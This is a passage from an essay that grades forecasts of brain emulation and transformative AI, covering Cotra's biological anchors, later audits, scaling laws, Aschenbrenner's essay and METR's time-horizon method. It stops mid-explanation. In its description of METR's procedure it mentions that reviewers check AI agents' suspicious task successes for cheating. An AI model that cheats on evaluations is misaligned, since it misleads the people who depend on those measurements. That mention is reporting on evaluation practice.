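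A 2023 experiment suggests why the wiring diagram wasn't enough. Researchers stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses, which a scan of the synapses alone misses at any resolution.

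The theory's best result so far comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that people spent 33 person-years correcting the computer's tracing. Philip Shiu and colleagues then used the connectome to build a very simple simulation. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant, which they tuned by hand. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to neurons involved in feeding, and the model also made correct predictions about grooming. This is modest evidence for scale separation, since the model left out nearly all the biology inside each cell.

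In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walks and grooms its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections with experience. Sandberg and Bostrom had set a harder milestone for invertebrates, which was to train an animal, scan it and check whether the copy still knew what the animal had learned. A model that cannot learn falls well short of this milestone, which nobody has reached.

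Public excitement went beyond what the science supported that September, when Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026), and includes the nerve cord that carries signals to and from the body. Within days, people had posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked at the code behind several of them and found that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a video in which the fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had been trained on one song and couldn't play others. In some projects, people had added a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, and that program produced most of the behavior.

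Success with flies may also transfer poorly to people. One fly's brain is much like another's, and Mineault points out that flies' wiring determines much of what they do, while a mammal's cortex depends more on learning. The largest synapse-level map of a mammal's brain, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, only about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

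### Which step fell behind

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were the factors most likely to hold emulation back. Computing power has stayed within the range they forecast. At its launch price, the 2025 graphics card used earlier to test Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts delivers about 50 billion operations per second per dollar. That is tens of times above the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers and several times below its trend for supercomputers. A million dollars' worth of these cards would still be about twenty times too slow for level 4.

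Simulations have also grown. The Conversation's *The Human Brain Project*, published in the project's later years, reported that the fastest supercomputers could simulate at most 1% of a human brain. By 2025 teams had run simulations close to human scale on large groups of graphics processors, using highly simplified neurons. Memory and the speed of connections between chips are now the main hardware limits. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one leading chip can supply, but also 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times more than that chip holds. Moravec's estimate of the operations per second needed for a whole human brain was no higher, because he assumed efficient programs rather than copied neurons.

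The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, largely because AI took over much of the tracing. At $100 each, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for imaging a mouse brain and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Better AI has since cut the errors that people must correct by a factor of ten or more, so the proofreading figure is probably out of date.

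Translation made the least progress. Microscope images show where a synapse is, but little about its strength or speed or which chemicals affect the neuron. Researchers could learn to predict these properties by recording an animal's neurons and then scanning the same animal, but they have very few such datasets. Recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, measured by the number of neurons and how often they are sampled. But no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with every individual signal visible, and physical limits may prevent this in mammals.

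The Human Brain Project's reviewers, Pipa and colleagues, wrote that enough information exists to construct large-scale models, but that running them cell by cell takes more computing power than most researchers have. This is compatible with a shortage of data for emulation. Modellers have enough data to build a plausible brain, but many different settings of the model fit the data equally well, and they can't tell which setting matches a real brain. An emulation has to match a real brain, so the shortage of data is the more serious obstacle for this theory.

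| Forecast | What happened by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: $1 million buys the computing power for level 4 between 2019 and 2042 | $1 million of graphics cards was about twenty times too slow in 2025 | 2019 failed, 2042 open |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: computing power and funding are the likeliest obstacles | Missing data on how neurons behave was a bigger obstacle, though money was also short | Partly held |
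| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008: human emulation before mid-century if level 5 is enough | No faithful emulation of a worm yet | Open |
| Markram, 2009: an artificial human brain within ten years | Nobody built one | Failed |
| Markram, 2013: a cell-level simulation of the human brain within a decade | The project ended without one | Failed |

Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated part of the problem. They warned that inferring function from images was a major uncertainty, and that skills useful only for emulation would be the hardest to forecast because few people worked on them and they had no large market. Chips had an enormous industry behind them, but in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world worked directly on brain emulation.

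### Would emulations come first?

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argued that emulations, or "ems", could arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. He had asked experts in various branches of AI how far their own field had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, which implied two to four centuries at the same pace. He thought emulation needed only fast computers, detailed scans and good models of brain cells, and he expected all three within about a century. Most of the book describes what would follow, including an economy of copied workers that might double in size every month or so.

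One strength of Hanson's argument was that emulation has a fixed target and researchers can measure how much of a brain they have scanned, whereas nobody in 2016 knew how far ordinary AI was from its goal. But his comparison of the two was uncertain, because his estimate of two to four centuries for ordinary AI was based on impressions of progress from a period when deep learning had only just taken hold. Sandberg and Bostrom had been more cautious, and listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

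By December 2026 AI was far ahead of brain emulation. Systems trained on data were proving long-standing mathematical conjectures and often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, while the best brain models could not store a memory. Hanson's claim is technically unresolved because people still dispute whether any AI has reached human level, but the evidence is heavily against it.

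In an online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues consider it increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, within a decade or so, for a few hundred million dollars at most. They think human emulation is much further off, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it at "likely a few decades away". Hanson's forecast that emulation would come first can hold only if every other route to human-level AI takes longer than that. Faster AI progress could speed up emulation, but it is unlikely to make his forecast come true, since the AI that did most of that work would probably have reached human level first.

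## Biological anchors: how much computation human-level AI would need

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg estimated how fast a computer must be to run something like a human mind, but not how much computation it takes to train one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model. She used the brain, a human lifetime and all of animal evolution as yardsticks, then estimated when a company could afford that much computation.

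She defined *transformative AI* (TAI) as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and associated it with economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%. The definition depends on AI's effects, so an AI could do well on every test and still not meet it if few people used it.

She measures computation in *FLOP*, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a training run ten orders of magnitude larger would take 3 × 10³³.

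### Six yardsticks

Cotra first made six estimates, which she called biological anchors, of how much computation researchers would need if they had only the methods of 2020.

The simplest anchor is the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Cotra put the brain's speed at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. Over 32 years, or a billion seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times the computation used to train GPT-3. But machines learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Human technology also tends to take far more resources to make than its natural counterparts. Cotra therefore raised the estimate a thousandfold.

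The evolution anchor is at the other extreme. Animals with nerve cells have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra guessed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three of the six anchors assume a neural network that runs about as fast as a brain. For these she used a formula:

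training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the computation the model does per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). Cotra set *F* at 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's rate, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. *N* is the number of separate pieces of experience the model needs. She derived it from the model's size, about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable settings, using a *scaling law*, a measured relationship, in this case between a model's size and the data it needs.

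*H* is the *effective horizon*, roughly how much experience the model must go through before a trainer can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, while learning a new profession might have a horizon of months or years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and used short, medium and long versions. The medium version runs from about 17 minutes to 12 days, with a midpoint on a log scale of about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds. At that midpoint, one piece of experience takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the anchor's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 10¹⁴ pieces.

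The last anchor also uses a brain-like speed, but bases the number of parameters on the size of the human genome, about 750 megabytes. Cotra doubted this anchor and checked it against mice, whose genome is about the same size. The anchor implied that a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person could be a tenth the size of a mouse's brain and cost about $2 million to train, but nobody had built one.

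| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The medians in the table come from the research group Epoch AI's step-by-step guide to the model. The weights come from Cotra's own text, because the guide swaps those of the short and long horizons.

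Cotra also gave no probability to training requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those below 10²⁷, because if 10²³ had been enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, which is partly why its median in the table is ten times the thousandfold figure.

### When someone could afford it

The other half of the model is a forecast of how fast the available computation will grow. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements in methods that let researchers reach the same ability with less computation. *Effective compute* is the computation used multiplied by these gains. The forecasts below come from Epoch AI's guide and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of other forecasters.

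| Trend from 2025 | Cotra's forecast | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold | 1.3 times |
| Spending | $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, doubling every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP | 1.4 times |
| Algorithmic progress | The FLOP needed for a given ability halve every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit | About 1.3 times |

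Together these make effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year after 2025, and more slowly once the limits apply. Cotra expected faster growth before 2025, as companies raised their spending to what they could already afford.

She combined the growth forecast with the weighted anchors and got an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her overall median date for TAI was 2050. The probability could not exceed 90%, because she gave a 10% chance that even evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would be too little, and assumed that TAI would not arrive this century in that case.

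### Six anchors, one theory

The model is a single-theory forecast because it depends on one central idea, that training computation determines when powerful AI arrives. It draws on neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics, and it averages six estimates that differ by up to thirteen orders of magnitude, but all six are estimates of how much computation training takes. If the central idea is wrong, neither these estimates nor the model's forecasts of hardware prices and spending can be used to predict the date.

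Averaging across anchors protected Cotra's forecast against the choice of a wrong anchor. It gave less protection against an error in the growth forecasts, which shifts the date for every anchor in the same direction. By contrast, Tetlock's hedgehogs did well as a group because their errors were in different directions and partly cancelled out.

### Crox's audit

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague, extended the model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy that forecast AGI, defined as AI that could readily do about 100% of cognitive tasks. In his version, AI takes over a growing share of the work of improving chips and algorithms, so progress speeds up as AI gets better. This moved the median forecast about ten years earlier, though accounts of the new median range from 2040 to 2043.

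In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data, mostly Epoch AI's measurements. The blogger Scott Alexander used this audit in February 2026 to work out what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports these yearly growth rates:

| | Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
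| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. Both forecasters were close on spending and hardware prices but left out the growing length of training runs. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

A small difference in yearly growth has a large effect over a long distance. The time needed to grow by ten orders of magnitude is 10 divided by the logarithm (base 10) of the yearly factor:

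- At 3.6 times a year: 10 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 18 years
- At 10.7 times a year: 10 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 9.7 years

The next table applies the same calculation to each anchor, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and holding growth constant.

| Anchor | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
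| Long horizon | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

Even with growth of 3.6 times a year, every anchor except evolution gives a date before Cotra's median of 2050, because the growth rate in her forecast fell after 2025. At 2.4 times a year, ten orders of magnitude take about 26 years. The dates in the right-hand column are probably too early for the more distant anchors. Crox thought spending could keep growing at the same pace only until about 2030, when the data centres for one company's next generation of models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The lifetime anchor's date has passed without TAI, which is some evidence against an estimate that Cotra considered unlikely.

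### How the algorithmic forecast went wrong

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that classify images. They retrained leading programs from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. The 2019 program needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

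She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined test but not for a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These were sensible reasons, and she warned that others might raise the rate instead.

As Alexander explains, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and fast on hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. About a third of Cotra's error came from her adjustment, because the unadjusted rate would have closed about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3. The rest came from relying on image classifiers.

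The threefold yearly rate is an estimate, which analysts infer by comparing how much computation different models need to reach the same performance. The result depends on the scale of the comparison. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beats older designs at large scale but does worse at small scale. Analysts who track the falling cost of matching an older model's test scores get rates well above ten times a year, though newer models may score well partly because they have seen the test questions. Still, every recent estimate is well above 1.3 times a year.

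### Why the corrected model gives 2030

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch's numbers, and that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. Crox's runs support a weaker conclusion, because he changed two things rather than one.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
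| With measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With a lower training requirement | 2032 |
| With both | Late 2028 |
| Average over Crox's scenarios | About 2030 |

Crox estimated that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model, so his figures differ a little from Alexander's. For the second change, he estimated that late-2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation would take six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox started from models of about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

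The lower requirement moved the date by eight years, and the faster growth moved it by about five or six. The audit therefore found fault with both the estimated size of the training run and the growth rates. The 2.5% was a judgment that Crox called hard to support with data, though he found that changing it had fairly little effect on the final date.

The change also removed the brain from the calculation, since Crox inferred the requirement from what existing AI could do. Later forecasters did something similar. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, keeps Cotra's idea of effective compute but estimates the requirement by extrapolating AI's results on a test of how long a coding task it can complete. The group thinks these results are better evidence than comparisons with the brain, which were among the few kinds of evidence available in 2020.

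### Can a guess about nematodes help date AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects superhuman AI to destroy humanity unless people change course, rejected the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He did not trust the anchors, since a brain and a computer program may use computation in completely different ways. He also expected AI methods to change too much for a forecaster to treat the change as ordinary algorithmic progress. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and people could by 1920, but a forecaster could not have predicted the date from trends in the efficiency of earlier machines. If existing methods would take until the 2050s to reach human-level AI, he expected researchers to find better ones first.

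The dispute is about whether rough guesses about something nobody understands can be combined into a useful estimate. People can estimate the number of car dealerships in a country fairly closely by multiplying several guesses, because the guesses are about familiar things and their errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two will typically produce a combined error of a factor between four and five. But multiplying the other quantities carefully does not help if one of them has nothing to do with the answer. Critics of Alexander's 2026 essay argued that the evolution anchor has this flaw, since almost all of its computation takes place in nematodes, from which we can learn nothing about how human intelligence arose.

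Alexander replied in advance to this objection that the high and low anchors cancel out, and that removing all of them except the medium-horizon one barely changes the result. The nematodes therefore had little effect on the forecast date, but the medium-horizon anchor could still be wrong. Its value depends heavily on the horizon, which Cotra could only guess.

The best defence of the method is empirical. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, had compared some human inventions with their natural counterparts and found fairly regular gaps, such as machines using 10 to 1,000 times more energy. If the gaps are similar across technologies, the brain can give a rough idea of how much computation an artificial mind will need. One defender called the method the worst way of forecasting AI "except all those other approaches", but admitted that the evidence for this regularity was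 small and fragile. He wanted more comparisons, and a check on whether the gaps had been the same in 1950 or 2000. The audit gives limited support to Yudkowsky on this point, because forecasters replaced the brain-based requirement as soon as they had something better.

Holden Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the model in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but thinks the method can help set limits on the date. Epoch AI's guide likewise calls training one enormous model a brute-force route, so the estimated date for it could serve as a soft upper limit on when TAI arrives. Used this way, the model's conclusion that powerful AI is likely this century may well be right, and finding a method that needs less computation would not refute it. But Cotra also published a median,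 which people used as a central estimate.

### How much hangs on one number?

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model was an elaborate way of stating one assumption, that computing hardware would keep getting cheaper. If it does, someone can eventually afford enough computation for human-level AI, even if that takes as much as evolution used. He also noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers.

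Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist's main objection was wrong, because AI seems on course to reach AGI before hardware stops getting cheaper. He still accepts the general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, because the input Nostalgebraist mentioned in passing turned out to be the worst.

Hadshar's comparison supports this. It kept Cotra's anchors but used three inputs inferred from forecasts in a 2022 tournament, which moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. Spending made the largest difference. The tournament's superforecasters expected much less of it, and their forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was already too low in 2023. Plausible-looking inputs could therefore move the date forty years later, even though measured inputs moved it well earlier.

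Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra for using single fixed values for core trends such as algorithmic progress and hardware prices, while giving wide distributions for the size of the training run. If she had treated these trends as uncertain too, the model would have given more probability to both very early and very late dates, and her 8% chance by 2030 would probably have been higher.

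### Were reasoning models the shift Yudkowsky expected?

In 2024 AI companies began releasing *reasoning models*, language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before they answer. These models improve with more computation both in training and when answering, and Cotra did not track the computation used in answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when these models appeared.

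GPT-5, released in 2025, probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Critics of Alexander argued that this change was the kind of break Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander considers it relevant but too small to count as a new paradigm.

Reasoning models fit only part of Yudkowsky's prediction. They show that a model of training computation can miss an important source of progress, but companies built them on the same kind of large trained network. The largest share of the biological anchors forecast's error came from underestimating how quickly algorithms would become more efficient. By December 2022, before anyone had released a reasoning model, Epoch AI had estimated that the computation needed for a given performance was halving every nine months. That is an efficiency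 gain of about 2.5 times a year, so the forecast of 1.3 times was already far too low.

Yudkowsky argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would invent new ones. So far, progress has come mostly from existing methods. His expectation of a shorter timeline looks much better than Cotra's median, but his main reason for it, that a new paradigm would emerge, has proved at most partly right.

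Alexander also overstates the evidence against Cotra's short-horizon anchor when he says it is ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds but is not yet AGI. Cotra's horizon measures how quickly a trainer can judge the model's progress, and a model trained on short pieces of text can learn to do much longer tasks. She noted that several researchers thought learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training, which is close to how companies have trained language models since. Even if effective compute had grown 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, it would have reached only about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2026, well below the anchor's median of 10³² FLOP.

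### Who was closer?

Some of Alexander's critics say simply that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky's most specific number came from a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at 50–50 odds on 2030, which he did not make entirely seriously. Cotra's and Yudkowsky's forecasts can still be compared if both are read as probabilities of transformative AI by 2030.

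| | If TAI arrives by 2030 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Yudkowsky, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These are Brier scores, so lower is better. Cotra's forecast has the better expected score if the true chance is below 29%, and Yudkowsky's does if it is above. Neither outcome has happened yet, so Yudkowsky has so far beaten only Cotra's median, judged by what other forecasters now expect.

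In late 2025 Yudkowsky, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy of letting a median forecast of 30 years guide its grants and of promoting that forecast over better-founded views. A researcher who had worked at an institute funded by Open Philanthropy replied that the median made little difference to technical grants, because people who fund AI safety mostly plan for scenarios in which such AI arrives early. The same discussion showed that Davidson had a working version of his model, with its shorter timeline, by December 2021, though his report did not come out until 2023. The organisation's researchers were therefore already working with dates earlier than 2050 before ChatGPT appeared.

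### Cotra's revisions and the grades

Cotra revised her median to 2040 in August 2022. She had learned that newer chips were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, that large companies paid half to a third of the rental prices she had assumed for computation, and that they used their chips more efficiently. She also now thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely, which on its own would have moved her median later. Alexander guessed in February 2026 that her date had moved earlier again.

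| Claim | What happened by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and gradual gains in efficiency drive AI progress | Most progress since 2020 came from these, with reasoning models adding computation at the answering stage | Held |
| Hardware prices fall steadily | The pace was close to the forecast, but by 2023 a dollar already bought more than Cotra had forecast for 2025 | Partly held |
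| Someone spends $1 billion on a training run by 2025 | Spending grew about as fast as forecast, but an estimate for GPT-4.5, a very large model of early 2025, was $400 million | Partly held |
| Algorithms improve about 1.3 times a year | About three times a year | Failed |
| One of the six anchors gives the size of the training run | No transformative model exists to compare them with | Open |
| TAI as likely as not by 2050 (2020 forecast) | Its time has not come, and most newer forecasts are earlier | Open |
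| TAI as likely as not by 2040 (2022 forecast) | Its time has not come | Open |

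## Extending the trend lines: scaling laws, Situational Awareness and time horizons

Cotra's model needed an estimate of how much computation human-level AI would take, and nobody could check that estimate. Many later forecasters leave it out and extend the observed trend of AI systems becoming more capable as effective compute grows. Their forecasts still depend on a single theory, that capabilities will keep rising with effective compute. The method also resembles the mechanical extrapolations that did better than the experts in Tetlock's study, so there is some reason to expect it to work over a few years.

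### What the scaling laws measured

The theory's scientific basis is a set of experiments on prediction error. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They scored each model by its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Loss fell smoothly as computation rose:

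*L* = *k* × *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

*L* is the loss, *C* is the training computation and *k* is a constant. Using ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely words, because e² is about 7.4. With ten times the computation, that number falls to about 5.9.

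The formula predicts a model's error, or loss, but not its abilities. Models with lower loss have tended to do better on other tests, but nobody can calculate from a loss of 1.8 whether a model will be able to debug a program. Forecasters link loss to abilities by looking at what earlier models could do.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, kept the general pattern but revised how developers should divide extra computation between model size and training text. Kaplan's team had advised spending it mostly on larger models. Their figures imply that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion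 adjustable settings. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which took about the same computation to train but had four times as many settings and less than a quarter as much training text. A scaling law therefore describes the training methods of its time, and better methods can shift the curve.

Error and ability can also follow different trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a case from December 2026. OpenAI's data on *perplexity* (the 7.4 in the example above) broke from their earlier trend, while two indexes of ability did not. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

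### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in June 2024, in a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He later used it as the investment thesis for a hedge fund, which had reached $1.5 billion according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*. He counted orders of magnitude from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023:

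1. The computation in the largest training runs grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times.
2. Algorithmic progress adds another half an order of magnitude. The two together multiply effective compute by ten every year.
3. "Unhobbling" adds more. This is his word for changes that get more use out of a trained model, such as teaching it to reason step by step or giving it tools.

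Dubach explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the count comes to roughly five orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2027. Aschenbrenner thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about as large, and he compared it to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Because another step of that size would start from the high-school student, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which was his standard for AGI.

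Aschenbrenner's growth rates were close to those in Crox's audit. Cotra's 2020 rate for algorithms was much further off, but Aschenbrenner had four more years of evidence.

The argument is weaker where it converts orders of magnitude into abilities. That conversion rests on a single earlier step of the same size, and the school comparison describes how the models seemed to people who used them. Unhobbling has no natural unit either. A chatbot becomes more useful when it gains a web browser, but no one can say how much extra computation would be equivalent.

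### Three audits of the essay

The first detailed audit of Situational Awareness appeared in June 2025. It started the essay's curve for training compute at GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By May 2025 the curve had reached about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Claude Opus 4, released that month, had used an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶, a little over half as much, while xAI's Grok 3 had used more than twice the curve's value at its own release. The audit concluded that the data roughly supported the essay's overall pace, but that the biggest single training jobs used 100,000 to 150,000 leading chips, compared with the roughly 300,000 implied by the essay's trend.

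The audit's figure for algorithms is less reliable than it looks. It multiplied reported gains from better training methods, model designs and data to get a total of between 3.5 and 10 times since GPT-4, then spread that total over 15 months, although GPT-4 had been out for 27. Over 27 months, the same gains come to between 1.7 and 2.8 times a year, below the essay's 3.2. Crox's audit, which gives a figure of about three times a year, is better support for Aschenbrenner's rate.

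A second review, in March 2026, covered the whole essay. Its organiser used Claude to check each claim against evidence on the web and Google's Gemini to criticise the results. The review found that the revenue forecast was the clearest miss. A scorecard published at the essay's two-year mark rated three predictions as on track and one as wrong, and left four undecided. Its writer also relied heavily on Claude to gather evidence, so agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between independent graders. The writer warned that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which favours the essay's numbers over its claims about strategy. Dubach, in May 2026, likewise found that the forecasts about computing and energy had held up better than the political ones.

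| Claim in the essay | Scorecard, mid-2026 | What happened by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation and algorithms each improve about 3.2 times a year | On track | Estimates of 3.6 and 3.0 times | Held |
| About $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Ahead of the forecast | Perhaps $600 billion | Held |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Behind, not graded | Anthropic was at $47 billion in May | Partly held |
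| Models outpace college graduates in 2025 or 2026 | On track | High test scores, weaker results on real work | Partly held |
| Open models fade | Wrong | The best were some months behind the leaders | Failed |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | Open | A year remains | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | Its time has not come | Open |

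The revenue and investment figures come from Wiblin's podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026. The March review had put the most generous revenue figure at $60 billion. Revenue then rose so quickly that the forecast may have been off by only months. In the three months before the recording, Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to double in less than two months, and at that pace it would have passed $100 billion in July. But Wiblin also calculated that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would equal the output of the whole world economy in early 2028, so a growth rate taken from a few good months is a poor guide to the following two years.

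Aschenbrenner was wrong about open models, which anyone can download and run. He expected companies to keep their best algorithms secret, so that open models would fall further behind. By mid-2026, according to the scorecard, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the leaders and much cheaper. American officials attribute part of this to *distillation*, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The scorecard's writer argued that this weakens the essay's case further, because a secret that rivals can copy cheaply gives no lasting advantage. One reader replied that the heavy investment in private companies shows that investors still see an advantage. That may be true of the most capable models, which do remain private, but the essay predicted that the gap would grow. Like some of Luu's futurists, Aschenbrenner was right about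 the inputs, but his conclusion also depended on how quickly methods would spread, which he misjudged.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Aschenbrenner's school ages were loose comparisons. METR has tried to measure ability in a unit that most people understand, which is the time a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the *time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

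1. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI attempts each task six times, with software tools. A program marks most of the results, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. Researchers fit a curve that links the AI's chance of success to the length of the task.
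4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

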